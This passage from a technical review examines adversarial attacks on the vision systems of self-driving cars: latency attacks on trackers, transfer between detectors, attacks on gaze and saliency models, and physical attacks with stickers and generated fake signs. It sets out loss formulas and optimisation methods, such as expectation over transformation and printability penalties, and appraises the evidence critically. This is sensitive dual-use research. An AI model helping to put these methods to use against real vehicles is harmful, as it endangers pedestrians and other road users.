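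Later attacks of this kind had larger reported effects. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) cites one, Overload, that made inference on a single image take ten times as long. But newer detectors don't use NMS, and their computing time doesn't depend on the number of objects. In *TrackFlood* (2026), Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues asked whether the problem had moved to the tracker, which compares every new detection with every existing track. With ten tracks, increasing the number of detections from 7 to 40 raises the number of comparisons from 70 to 400.

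They attacked YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR on KITTI, a public set of driving videos, and timed the programs on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for embedded use. They trained a separate universal perturbation for each detector and each limit on the change per pixel. The detector's own time stayed within 1% of normal. With the tracker ByteTrack, the combined time for detection and tracking changed as follows:

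| Detector | Limit 8/255 | Limit 32/255 | Frames over 33 ms at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 1.47 times | 6.90 times | 62% |
| YOLO26 | 1.18 times | 3.10 times | 0% |
| RT-DETR | 1.09 times | 1.90 times | 26% |

At an attack strength of 8/255, no frame missed the 33-millisecond deadline for running at 30 frames a second. At 32/255, a different tracker, OC-SORT, missed it on every frame when used with YOLOv10. The attack can therefore cause missed deadlines, but at the strength researchers usually allow, it would probably make little difference to a car.

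Gu and colleagues also cite EVADE, a re-evaluation which reports that several published attacks on NMS lose most of their effect on other hardware or in other model formats. A slowdown measured on one computer is therefore weak evidence that the same attack will slow another.

### Transfer between models

An attacker who lacks the target's weights has to rely on perturbations transferring from another model, and the early results were discouraging. Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on a Faster R-CNN model. These cut mAP from 61.07 to 22.15 on a model that had more training data but the same backbone (the part of the network that extracts features). On a model with a different backbone, mAP fell only from 69.14 to 66.01.

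Adding together perturbations from different models strengthened the attack. For R-FCN, another two-stage detector, one perturbation reduced mAP from 78.06 to 74.68, a second reduced it to 72.78, and their sum reduced it to 67.25. The sum changed the image more than either perturbation alone, but, as before, shuffling it removed nearly all of its effect.

Later ensemble attacks compute one perturbation against several substitute models at once. They minimise α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + …, where each L is the adversarial loss on one substitute and the weights α sum to 1. Nguyen and colleagues describe two such methods, CAT and EBAD. CAT also alters objects that usually appear alongside the target, so that the false label fits its surroundings. EBAD queries the victim model and revises the attack according to its output.

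Testing an attack on a model it was trained on doesn't show whether it transfers to other models. Wang and colleagues trained their attack on an ensemble of YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet. They justified this choice by noting that 55% of 1,696 detection projects on GitHub used one of the three, but they demonstrated the attack on the same three models. Similarly, a perturbation that Shapira and colleagues trained on three YOLO versions slowed all three, but one trained on YOLOv5 alone slowed neither YOLOv3 nor YOLOv4.

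The latency attack did not transfer to YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, but it acted as a hiding attack on them, leaving only 10% and 5% of their original detections. The perturbation was strong, and the loss of image quality alone might explain much of this drop.

### The benchmark of Nguyen and colleagues

To compare attacks under common conditions, Nguyen and colleagues ran five of them on the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017, with ten queries per image. In a white-box attack, a query is one update step. They limited the change per pixel to 10/255, except for the two patch attacks, DPatch and DPAttack, which do not work under such a limit.

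Their measure is the percentage drop in mAP, (1 − attacked mAP / clean mAP) × 100. The clean values were 58.10 for Faster R-CNN and 52.80 for YOLOv3. The drops below are recalculations from the attacked scores in their tables:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| TOG, untargeted | 55.6% | 58.9% |
| TOG, hiding | 30.8% | 39.2% |
| TOG, appearing | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| EBAD, victim as the only substitute | 22.4% | 22.0% |
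| EBAD, both models as substitutes | 22.5% | 19.7% |
| CAT, both models as substitutes | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| DPAttack | 20.0% | 14.8% |
| DPatch | 6.4% | 4.0% |

Three percentages in the published tables don't match the scores beside them. The tables list 60.22% for the untargeted TOG attack on YOLOv3, but the scores give 58.9%, which changes nothing important. They list 14.77% for the appearing attack on Faster R-CNN, where the scores give 22.5%, and 22.68% for DPAttack on YOLOv3, where the scores give 14.8%. If the scores are right, DPAttack falls from fourth to seventh among the eight attacks on YOLOv3.

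The ranking partly reflects the test conditions. DPatch normally needs at least 1,000 steps, so ten steps are too few to judge it well. EBAD did slightly better with one query than with ten in most cases. Nguyen and colleagues observed that EBAD's perturbation shrank from the full limit to about half the limit over successive steps.

TOG's hiding attack is a bigger puzzle. Chow and colleagues reported a 99% drop for YOLOv3 on COCO with ten steps and a tighter limit, compared with 39.2% in the benchmark. The COCO images and model weights differ, but the clean scores are similar, so the rewritten code may well be the cause. The benchmark compares particular implementations, so a more capable attacker could do much better than its figures suggest.

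To test how well attacks transfer between detectors, Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD on 500 images with seven detectors, using each as both substitute and victim. Seven of the 49 pairs use the same detector in both roles, which makes them white-box tests, and their average drop is 21.7%. The other 42 pairs average 7.1%, ranging from 2.95% to 19.05%. Attacks did not reliably transfer better between detectors that share a backbone.

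The average drop of 7.1% is less meaningful than it seems, because random noise with the same limit reduced the performance of the same kinds of detector by 2.4% to 5.9% in a separate test on all 5,000 images. For some pairs, slight image degradation could account for nearly the whole drop.

The transformer detector DETR had the smallest white-box drop, 8.0%, and Nguyen and colleagues count it among the relatively robust models. But perturbations computed on two other detectors caused a slightly larger drop in DETR than EBAD's white-box attack did. An attack with full knowledge of a model should be more effective, so the small white-box drop may mean that EBAD is poorly suited to DETR. In the larger test, an attack computed on other models caused a 25.5% drop in DETR.

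That larger test measured how far EBAD's perturbations carry over to other detectors. Nguyen and colleagues write of 26 unseen detectors. Their results table lists 23, of which three or four had played a part in computing the perturbation, depending on the ensemble. These are some of the drops on detectors that had played no part:

| Detector | Random noise | Two substitutes | Four substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
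| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 backbone | 5.3% | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| DETR | 5.5% | 16.6% | 25.5% |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8% | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Grounding DINO, larger version | 2.5% | 4.1% | 6.1% |

More varied substitutes made the attack stronger on every detector. The attack affected newer models less, including RTMDet, a more recent one-stage detector, and Grounding DINO, which was trained on images and text. This may be because the substitutes were all older designs. When Nguyen and colleagues used a pair of substitutes that included GLIP, which was also trained on images and text, the drop for the smaller Grounding DINO rose from 5.8% to 8.0%. Similarity between models therefore seems to matter, but the effect remained small. All of these detectors date from before 2025, so the test doesn't show how current ones would respond to an attack designed for them.

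### Small objects

Nguyen and colleagues also broke down the drops by object size, counting objects that covered less than 32 × 32 pixels as small and those that covered more than 96 × 96 as large. With four substitutes, the ResNet-101 version of Faster R-CNN lost 33.0% on small objects and 20.9% on large ones, while RTMDet-L lost 23.3% and 8.3%. Most detectors lost more on small objects, but the main YOLOv3 model, which was one of the substitutes, lost more on large ones.

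Most objects that appear small in road images are far away. With a camera focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears about 50 pixels high and 20 wide at 34 metres, and counts as small beyond that distance. An attack that works only at long range would delay detection, and the detector would have another chance to find the pedestrian in every frame as they appeared larger.

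The percentages probably exaggerate the difference. Detectors usually score lower on small objects, and a loss of 5 points is 25% of a score of 20 but only 8% of a score of 60. The noise test also has no breakdown by size, so some of the extra loss on small objects might occur with any disturbance that blurs fine detail.

### From stored images to a moving car

Digital tests are good for isolating causes because researchers can run controls such as Xie and colleagues' shuffled perturbations. To use such an attack on a moving car, however, an attacker would have to compute perturbations fast enough to keep up with the camera. At 30 frames a second, eleven new frames arrive during the 0.37 seconds that TOG's hiding attack takes to perturb one. A universal perturbation is fast enough, but the strongest ones in these experiments required the target model's weights, which carmakers have little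 reason to publish.

The attacker must also get the perturbation to the detector. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who has taken over the image processor, the camera driver or the data link, or who can inject light into the sensor. They leave patches and projected light, which need no such access, to future work.

mAP is also a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. Only eight of COCO's 80 classes are road users, traffic lights or stop signs. If every class starts with the same score, an attack that halves only those eight scores lowers mAP by 5%. mAP could fall by the same amount if the detector missed objects such as cups and chairs but still found every pedestrian.

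## Experiments on saliency models

An object detector can miss a pedestrian or report one who isn't there, and both errors are easy to describe. A saliency model outputs a map of where people look or which object stands out, rather than a list of objects. Whether an error in this map causes harm depends on how the car uses the map, but most experiments on saliency models evaluate only the map.

### Predicting where a driver looks

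In driving research, saliency models mostly predict where a driver will look. *Towards Robust Unsupervised Attention Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Bi et al., 2025) suggests that a car could devote more of its computing power to the regions a driver would watch, and that the predicted gaze map could help explain the car's decisions. In *See, Attend and Brake* (Aksoy, Yazıcı and Kasap, 2020), a second network uses the predicted map to decide whether to brake.

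The models are trained on recordings of people's eye movements. For the DR(eye)VE dataset, eight drivers took turns on the same route over two months, which produced 74 videos of up to five minutes each. These drivers were actually driving, but Aksoy and colleagues found too little braking in the videos to study braking decisions. *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) presents the BDD-A dataset, which uses crowd-sourced driving videos with turns, lane changes and braking in cluttered scenes. Its scenes are more varied than those in DR(eye)VE, but its gaze data come from 45 people who watched the clips in a laboratory and imagined that they were driving.

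Drivers look at the road ahead most of the time, so a model can score well by marking the middle of every frame. Qi and colleagues call this central bias and warn that it makes models overlook important objects at the side. *SalM²* (2025) presents a very small gaze predictor for real-time use. The predictor combines the image with information about the meaning of the scene to try to capture glances away from the road ahead.

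The usual score is the correlation between the predicted map and the recorded one. It is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. A negative value means the model tends to mark places where people did not look.

### An attack on gaze prediction

Three groups published attacks on saliency models in 2019, and each described its work as the first of its kind. Only one of the three attacked gaze predictors. Borji, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models*, use two pictures: the image to alter, I, and a guide image, G, whose salient regions lie elsewhere. They want the model to return G's map for a picture that still looks like I. The attack works as follows:

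1. Choose a layer inside the network and run both images through the network up to that layer. In SalGAN, one of the models they attacked, the chosen layer outputs 1,024 feature maps, each a grid of 6 × 8 numbers.
2. Select 32 of these feature maps, taking the same 32 for both images.
3. Measure how far each pair of feature maps differs, and average the result over the 32 pairs.
4. Calculate how each pixel of the altered image affects this average, and shift the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it.
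5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until the predicted map for the altered image nearly matches the map for G, or until the number of steps reaches a limit.

Step 3 uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the values of the two feature maps at the same grid cell. For example, if a feature map had only two cells, with values 0.2 and 0.8 for the altered image and 0.8 and 0.2 for the guide, the divergence would be 0.2 ln(0.25) + 0.8 ln(4) = 0.83. Once the altered image reached 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence would fall to 0.03. The attack failed when the feature maps were paired wrongly, so each one has to move towards its own counterpart.

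The untargeted version has no guide image. It pushes the feature maps of the altered image as far as possible from those of the original, and any wrong prediction counts as a success. In the published examples of the targeted attack, the perturbation stays below 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 18 brightness levels out of 255. This is a looser limit than the 8 or 10 levels used in most of the detector experiments.

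Borji and colleagues attacked five families of model in twelve variants. All twelve had learned from SALICON, a dataset of everyday photographs that shares its name with one of the families. For one SALICON variant, the correlation with human gaze fell from 0.748 to 0.279 under the targeted attack and to −0.262 under the untargeted one. The other variants behaved similarly:

| | Lowest of the 12 variants | Highest of the 12 variants |
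|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.700 | 0.808 |
| Targeted attack | 0.266 | 0.419 |
| Untargeted attack | −0.471 | −0.164 |

The correlation that remains after the targeted attack probably reflects people's tendency to look at the middle of a photograph, which is present in the maps for both I and G. Shuffled AUC, a second score in the same experiment, discounts this tendency and equals 0.5 for a map that predicts no better than chance. Under the targeted attack it was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every variant, so the models' maps contained essentially no information about where people look in the particular picture.

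The attacker needs only the weights of the layers up to the one he attacks. For one model, GazeGAN, attacking the sixth of 17 layers worked about as well as attacking the output. This could matter because many saliency models build on public image classifiers. If a developer left the early layers unchanged, an attacker could download their weights. Retraining those layers might be enough to stop him, though, because perturbations made for one model transferred poorly to others. The drop in performance was slight even between two versions of the same model, one of which also processed a smaller copy of the image.

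### Fooling the model and fooling people

A lower predicted saliency does not always mean that the model is wrong. Aberman, He and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Saliency Prior for Reducing Visual Distraction*, wanted to edit photographs so that people would look less at a distracting object. They searched for an image Ĩ that minimises

‖M ∘ (S(Ĩ) − T)‖² + β ‖(1 − M) ∘ (Ĩ − I)‖².

M marks the region to edit, S is the saliency model, and T is the desired saliency, usually zero. The first term lowers the predicted saliency inside the region, and the second keeps the rest of the picture as it was.

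A search that could change pixels freely found noise that made the model assign low saliency to a region that still stood out to the eye, which is an adversarial attack in the usual sense. When the search was limited to recolouring, warping and similar edits, the object in the region blended into its surroundings, and an eye-tracking study confirmed that people looked at it less.

These two results would pose different threats on the road. A human driver could still see the pedestrian if the noise fools only the model, but camouflage that makes the pedestrian less noticeable would endanger him whether a person or software is driving.

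### Attacks on salient object detection

Salient object detection classifies each pixel as salient or not salient. The attack in *ROSA* (Li, Li and Yu, 2019) resembles Dense Adversary Generation but targets pixels instead of region proposals. It also stops if the total change to any pixel reaches a set limit.

Researchers usually score these models with the F-measure, which combines precision P, the share of marked pixels that belong to the object, with recall R, the share of the object that the model marks:

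F = 1.3 · P · R / (0.3 · P + R).

The formula weights precision more heavily than recall. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.81, while one with the two values swapped scores 0.65. This weighting is wrong for finding hazards, because missing part of a pedestrian is worse than marking some of the nearby pavement.

Wang, Lai and colleagues, whose survey of salient object detection includes its own attack test, adapted Dense Adversary Generation to three models. They used 1,800 images, 300 from each of six datasets. The table gives the highest F-measure over all thresholds for each combination:

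| Perturbation computed on | SRM | DGRL | PiCANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.848 |
| SRM | 0.263 | 0.780 | 0.842 |
| DGRL | 0.778 | 0.248 | 0.844 |
| PiCANet | 0.772 | 0.799 | 0.253 |

The attack removed about 70% of the score when it used the model's own weights. A perturbation from another model lowered the score by only 0.03 on average. In a separate test on the same images, mild random noise lowered the same three models' scores by 0.04 on average, so a black-box attacker would have gained nothing over adding mild noise.

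*LeNo* (Wang, Wan and Tang, 2022) reports stronger transfer. Perturbations computed on GateNet lowered that model's F-measure on one dataset from 0.944 to 0.274. The same altered images lowered EDNet's F-measure by 0.41 to 0.52 and PFSNet's by 0.24 to 0.37. PiCANet's fell by at least 0.07, compared with at most 0.006 in the earlier test.

Perturbation size probably explains much of this difference. Wang, Wan and Tang allowed a change of up to 20 brightness levels per pixel, whereas the average change in the earlier test was less than one level. So the finding that attacks on saliency models transfer poorly may hold only for very faint perturbations. Wang, Wan and Tang also suggest that transfer depends on how similar the two models' designs are.

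One result is relevant to cars with more than one kind of sensor. BBSNet combines a colour image with a depth map, which gives the distance to each point. An attack on the colour image alone cut its F-measure from 0.907 to 0.340. Two other models that use depth fell only to 0.795 and 0.771 on the same images, but the attack had not used their weights. The clean depth map therefore did not protect the model whose weights the attacker knew. The test used ordinary photographs with depth maps, and lidar in traffic may behave differently.

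Perturbations that target image classifiers do much less damage. *SAD* (Tran, Patrick and colleagues, 2020) tested the saliency model BASNet on images altered to attack the classifier VGG-16. The correlation between BASNet's maps and the correct ones fell from 0.912 to 0.843 under a one-step attack, but only to 0.909 under DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.

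### Defences for saliency models

Li and colleagues propose a defence, also called ROSA. It is based on the assumption that an adversarial perturbation works only if its pixels keep their exact arrangement. ROSA divides the image into small patches of similar colour and randomly shuffles the pixels within each patch, which breaks up the perturbation but leaves the outlines of objects mostly intact. The saliency model, retrained to handle shuffled images, then predicts a rough map. A final step refines the map by giving similar saliency to pixels with similar colours.

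Li and colleagues argue that the shuffling also stops an attacker from calculating gradients, because it has no trainable parameters. This argument is weak because gradients can pass through a fixed rearrangement of pixels, and an attacker who knew of the defence could average the gradients over many random shuffles. According to Wang, Wan and Tang, ROSA also lowers accuracy on clean images and adds more than a second of computing time per image. A car receiving 30 frames a second would get at least 30 new frames in that time.

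LeNo, their own defence, instead adds learned noise inside the network and takes almost no extra time. It outperformed ROSA in most tests, by no more than 0.036 in F-measure on attacked images. But they generated the attacked images using undefended models, so the results don't show how well LeNo would withstand an adaptive attack.

Cleaning the image can also do more harm than the attack. Tran and colleagues reduced the attacked images to three bits of colour, a standard countermeasure for classifiers, and BASNet's correlation under the one-step attack fell from 0.843 to 0.599. When they instead used their own method, which compresses the background more than the salient regions, the correlation rose to 0.862.

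### Noise and weather in driving footage

Qi and colleagues tested gaze predictors on images from driving, though without an attacker. They took frames from BDD-A, DR(eye)VE and DADA-2000, a dataset that includes crashes, and added two kinds of noise, motion blur, compression, fog and snow. The models had learned only from clean images. One of them, Multi-Branch, had these correlations with recorded gaze:

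| Dataset | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-A | 0.570 | 0.173 | 0.428 | 0.553 | 0.488 |
| DADA-2000 | 0.413 | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.390 | 0.367 |
| DR(eye)VE | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.445 |

On BDD-A, random noise reduced the correlation by 70%, so a gaze predictor can evidently fail this badly without an attack. The targeted attack on the SALICON variant reduced the correlation by 63%, on different images and with a far less visible change.

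The same noise made almost no difference on DR(eye)VE, possibly because of central bias. If the drivers in a dataset nearly always look straight ahead, a model can score well by marking the middle of the frame, even when noise hides the rest. A stable score would then suggest that the model's predictions did not depend on the scene, rather than that the model was robust.

Other models held up better on BDD-A. The score of Qi and colleagues' model, whose training included blends of different scenes, fell only from 0.628 to 0.563 under Gaussian noise. None of these figures measures how the models would respond to a perturbation computed against them. In the tests by Wang, Lai and colleagues, PiCANet withstood noise and blur better than the other two deep models, but the attack computed against its own weights lowered its score about as much as theirs.

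### Attacks that use explanation maps

Some attacks on detectors and classifiers use explanation maps. RAD (Relevance Attack on Detectors) changes the image to shift the explanation map's emphasis away from the object. The map and the detection score come from the same network, so disturbing one tends to disturb the other.

Dual Attention Suppression applies a related idea to vehicle camouflage. It draws the model's explanation map away from the vehicle and keeps the painted pattern ordinary-looking so that people take little notice. "Attention" in the name refers to both the model's explanation map and the attention of human observers. Both methods succeed only if a detector or classifier gives a wrong answer, so their results are evidence about those models.

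In *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism*, Nadella, Barua and colleagues (2022) added attention modules to a network that predicts the steering angle from camera images. These modules give more weight to some internal features than to others and use no human gaze data. The researchers then attacked the network on stored images, both with and without the modules.

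The modules reduced the mean squared error under a multi-step attack from 4.763 to 2.581, which Nadella and colleagues report as a 46% gain in robustness. These errors are in squared radians. Their square roots give typical errors of about 125 degrees without the modules and 92 degrees with them, compared with about 13 degrees for the plain network on clean images. Both versions would be useless for steering under this attack. The experiment is relevant to end-to-end driving because it shows an attack changing a predicted steering command, but it provides no evidence about saliency models.

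### From a wrong map to a wrong action

Papers on attacks against saliency models often mention self-driving cars as a reason for concern. Borji and colleagues cite two works for "security-related automatic drive applications". One is the paper that introduced DR(eye)VE, a dataset rather than a control system. The other is about controlling electric motors, where "saliency" is a magnetic property of the rotor. Wang, Lai and colleagues write that salient object detection plays a significant role in processing the sensor signals of autonomous vehicles, citing one source.

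An attack on a saliency model could endanger people in this way only if a car on the road used such a model to decide how to drive. None of the papers above names a car that does, and Autoware's published design has no such component. Carmakers don't publish their full designs, however, so some cars could use one. A production car might instead use a gaze predictor only to judge whether the driver is paying attention. An attack could then cause a false warning or suppress a real one, without directly affecting the brakes or steering.

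The attack would also have to work on images from a car's camera. The attacks described here used everyday photographs, and *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* (2023) used images taken from above. No published adversarial attack on a gaze predictor seems to use driving footage. Such a test is probably technically feasible, since BDD-A is available and the method of Borji and colleagues would need little change. Testing on single frames would still leave out the effects of printing, distance and lighting, which a physical attack has to survive.

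Finally, the wrong saliency map would have to change what the car does. The braking system of Aksoy and colleagues comes closest to allowing a test of this. They labelled a BDD-A frame as braking if the car's speed fell by more than 0.5 metres per second within one second, and trained the system's second network to predict this label from the saliency map alone. They tested it on 2,717 stored frames, and no car or simulator acted on its predictions.

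Aksoy and colleagues measured the network's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a higher braking score to a random braking frame than to a random one without braking. Guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.540 with one version of the gaze predictor and 0.521 with another. The second version predicted gaze far better, with a correlation of 0.57, while no version of the first kind exceeded 0.35. More accurate maps therefore did not lead to better braking decisions. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that maps one second apart look too similar for the network to tell when a driver brakes.

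Qi and colleagues report more success with gaze maps in a simplified task, where a network chooses among driving decisions and gives a reason for each, but this also involves only classification, with no moving car. Neither group attacked its system. The braking network's AUC of 0.54 is barely above chance, so it has little predictive skill for an attack to remove. An attacker might still be able to force a particular answer, such as braking on an empty road. However, there seems to be no published experiment, even in simulation, in which an attack on a saliency model changed a braking or steering decision.

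## Physical experiments with signs, pedestrians and vehicles

The published attacks on saliency models all altered stored images. For object detectors and sign classifiers, researchers have also printed adversarial patterns, put them in front of a camera and recorded the model's output. A physical attacker has less control over the model's input, because the printer, distance, light and lens all change the pattern.

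### Why printing spoils a digital perturbation

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe four difficulties in physically attacking road signs. The camera's distance and angle to the sign change as the car moves. The attacker can alter a sign but not the scenery behind it, whereas a digital perturbation usually covers the whole image. A change of a few brightness levels may be too faint for the camera to register. Printers also reproduce colours imperfectly.

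Movement weakens a faint perturbation because each change must have the right direction for its own pixel. If the camera moves slightly, the printed dots fall on different pixels, where many of them push the score the wrong way. For the same reason, perturbations lost nearly all their effect when Xie and colleagues shuffled them.

Printing errors in colour can be much larger than the perturbation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) allowed for a 3D printer that makes each colour channel up to 30% too strong or too weak. For a pixel of brightness 128, that is an error of up to 38 levels, while many digital attacks change a pixel by no more than 8 or 10.

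Cameras capture less fine detail from farther away. A stop sign 76 centimetres wide is about 30 pixels across in an image taken from 25 metres away with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the pattern on the sign is 300 dots across, each camera pixel averages a block of 10 × 10 dots, and a fine checkerboard becomes plain grey.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye and colleagues' remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views. For an attack on a classifier, he solves

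x* = arg max E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn from T.

Here x is the original object or image and x′ is the altered one. T is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and t is one draw from it, such as a particular rotation and lighting. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class y* in that view. The function d measures how different the altered object looks from the original in the same view, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. E is the average over all views.

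Nobody can compute that average exactly, so at each step the program draws a new batch of random views, averages the gradient over the batch and adjusts the pattern slightly. For a solid object, each view is a 3D rendering. Each rendered pixel is a constant plus a weighted sum of pixels in the object's surface texture, so the program can compute the gradient with respect to the texture.

The same idea works for hiding attacks if the attacker minimises the average detection score. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian whenever the score exceeds 0.25, and the attacker considers three patterns:

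| Pattern | Near | Middle distance | Far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

An attacker who optimised for the near view alone would choose A over B, even though A fails at the other two distances. B scores better than A under EOT, but C scores best, even though the detector still finds the pedestrian from far away with C. A good average therefore doesn't guarantee success in every view, which matters on the road because the detector gets a new view with every frame.

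Athalye and colleagues tested the method on InceptionV3, a general image classifier. On average, the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen class to 1,000 altered images in 96.4% of random simulated views, and to 200 altered 3D models in 83.4%. The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10.

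Covering a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change, and the method does not guarantee that the change will work in conditions outside that range.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Eykholt and colleagues combine a similar average with a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. They minimise

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)]

over the perturbation δ. The terms are as follows:

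- M is a mask, equal to 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 elsewhere, so no part of the perturbation falls on the background. ‖M·δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ is its weight.
- The xᵢ are images of the sign. Some are real photographs from various distances and angles, and others have simulated changes of brightness or position. Tᵢ rotates and scales the perturbation to match the sign in image i.
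- J is the classifier's loss. It falls as the output f approaches the attacker's class y*.
- NPS is the non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues took from an earlier attack on face recognition.

They included real photographs because simulated views may miss physical effects. Athalye and colleagues used only simulated views and pointed out that collecting photographs can be expensive.

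The non-printability score is

NPS = Σ Π |p̂ − p′|.

The score multiplies the distances from each colour p̂ in the perturbation to all the printable colours p′, then adds up the products for all the colours in the perturbation. The product is zero if the colour is printable. If a printer can produce only the grey shades 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a shade of 0.5 scores 0, a shade of 0.6 scores 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015, and a shade of 1.0 scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. The last two are equally far from the nearest printable shade, but 1.0 scores three times as much as 0.6, so the score is only a rough guide to the error in print.

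Athalye and colleagues instead treat colour error as one more random transformation. This suits a printer whose errors vary between prints, as their printer's did.

Smoothing deals with the loss of detail. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, add a multiple of the total variation to their loss:

TV = Σ (|P(i, j+1) − P(i, j)| + |P(i+1, j) − P(i, j)|).

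P(i, j) is the brightness of the pattern in row i and column j, so the sum measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while a gradual rise from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1. Minimising total variation favours broad shapes that remain visible when a distant camera blends neighbouring dots.

When Zhu and colleagues left out the smoothing term, their attack on Faster R-CNN became weaker, with an mAP of 37.81 instead of 29.27, and their attack on SSD became very slightly stronger. They measured this on digital images that had never been printed, so the comparison doesn't test the main reason for smoothing.

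### Altered signs, from classifiers to detectors

Eykholt and colleagues' attack using stickers on stop signs is among the best-known results in the field. They attacked two sign classifiers that they had built themselves. One recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German stop signs, and reached 95.7%.

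In the stationary test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres). Angles reached 60 degrees, but only photographs from 5 feet exceeded 30 degrees, and all those from 25 feet or more were head-on. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the classifier classified the altered sign as the chosen speed limit and the unaltered sign correctly from the same position.

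One sticker pattern succeeded in all 15 photographs with the American classifier, and another succeeded in 10. A pattern for the German-trained classifier succeeded in 12. With so few photographs, each one changes the success rate by almost 7 percentage points. Some patterns succeeded only by a small margin. From 5 feet at 45 degrees, for example, the classifier gave the speed limit sign a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

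In the drive-by test, a phone mounted on a car filmed the sign as the car approached along a straight track from about 250 feet (76 metres), at up to 20 miles per hour (32 km/h). Every tenth frame was classified. The stickers succeeded in 84.8% of these frames with one classifier and in 87.5% with the other. A printed sign with a fainter perturbation over its whole surface succeeded in every frame tested.

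The researchers cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped less precisely, the classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label in 70% and 60% of cases on average, though they still misclassified the sign in 90% and 100%. The results therefore apply only to classifying a sign that has already been located in the image.

Lu and colleagues, who had already argued that such attacks posed no danger to vehicles, replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), they showed that Eykholt and colleagues' attacks did not fool the leading detectors of the time. A detector is harder to mislead because it examines many overlapping regions of different sizes and needs only one good region to find the sign.

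The word "currently" in the title was apt, because Eykholt's group soon extended its method to a YOLO detector. In 2018, Chen and colleagues used expectation over transformation to attack Faster R-CNN in *ShapeShifter*. Two of the surveys list the altered stop signs from that paper. Both attacks targeted detectors that are now several generations old.

### False signs from an image generator

More recent work has moved from altering real signs to making fake ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, an appearing attack. It generates images that are meant to look like street art or a logo to people but that a detector classifies as a stop sign or a speed limit sign.

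The pictures come from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the image fits a written description. Earlier attacks of this kind adjusted the pattern's pixels directly. Ma and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and adjust its starting noise and one of its text inputs, so the result is still the kind of picture the generator normally makes. They minimise L = Lₛ + λL_d.

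The detection loss L_d is the average of max(0, τ − c)² over the candidate boxes that best match the picture's position, where c is a box's score for the target sign and τ is the score at which the detector reports the sign. With τ at 0.25, a box with a score of 0.05 adds 0.04 to the sum before averaging, and a box that has passed the threshold adds nothing.

Lₛ is 1 minus the similarity between the picture and the description of what people should see in it, as measured by CLIP, a model that scores how well images and text match. When Ma and colleagues removed Lₛ, the attack on stop-sign detection still worked in 88.6% of simulated images, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP". When they removed L_d, the success rate fell to 0.9%.

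In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues generated stop signs with one feature missing and showed them to a detector and to 100 people. Without the text, the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of the images, while people did so in only 19%. Without the usual shape, the figures were 62% for the detector and 35% for people. The detector evidently depended much less on the text than people did, which may explain why the word is unnecessary.

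For the physical test, they filmed the printed pictures outdoors from 30 metres down to 0, from several angles, with a camera configured like those of Baidu's Apollo driving system. The target was YOLOv5, the detector on which they had computed the attack. These are the shares of frames in which it reported the false sign:

| False sign | Sun | Cloud | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
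| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues report an overall rate of 83.3%, which combines averages of about 69% for the stop sign and about 98% for the speed limit sign. One possible reason for the difference is their recommendation to start from an image of a real sign when the generator has little information about that type. In simulation, starting from a real image raised the success rate for the speed limit sign from 14.6% to 82.5%.

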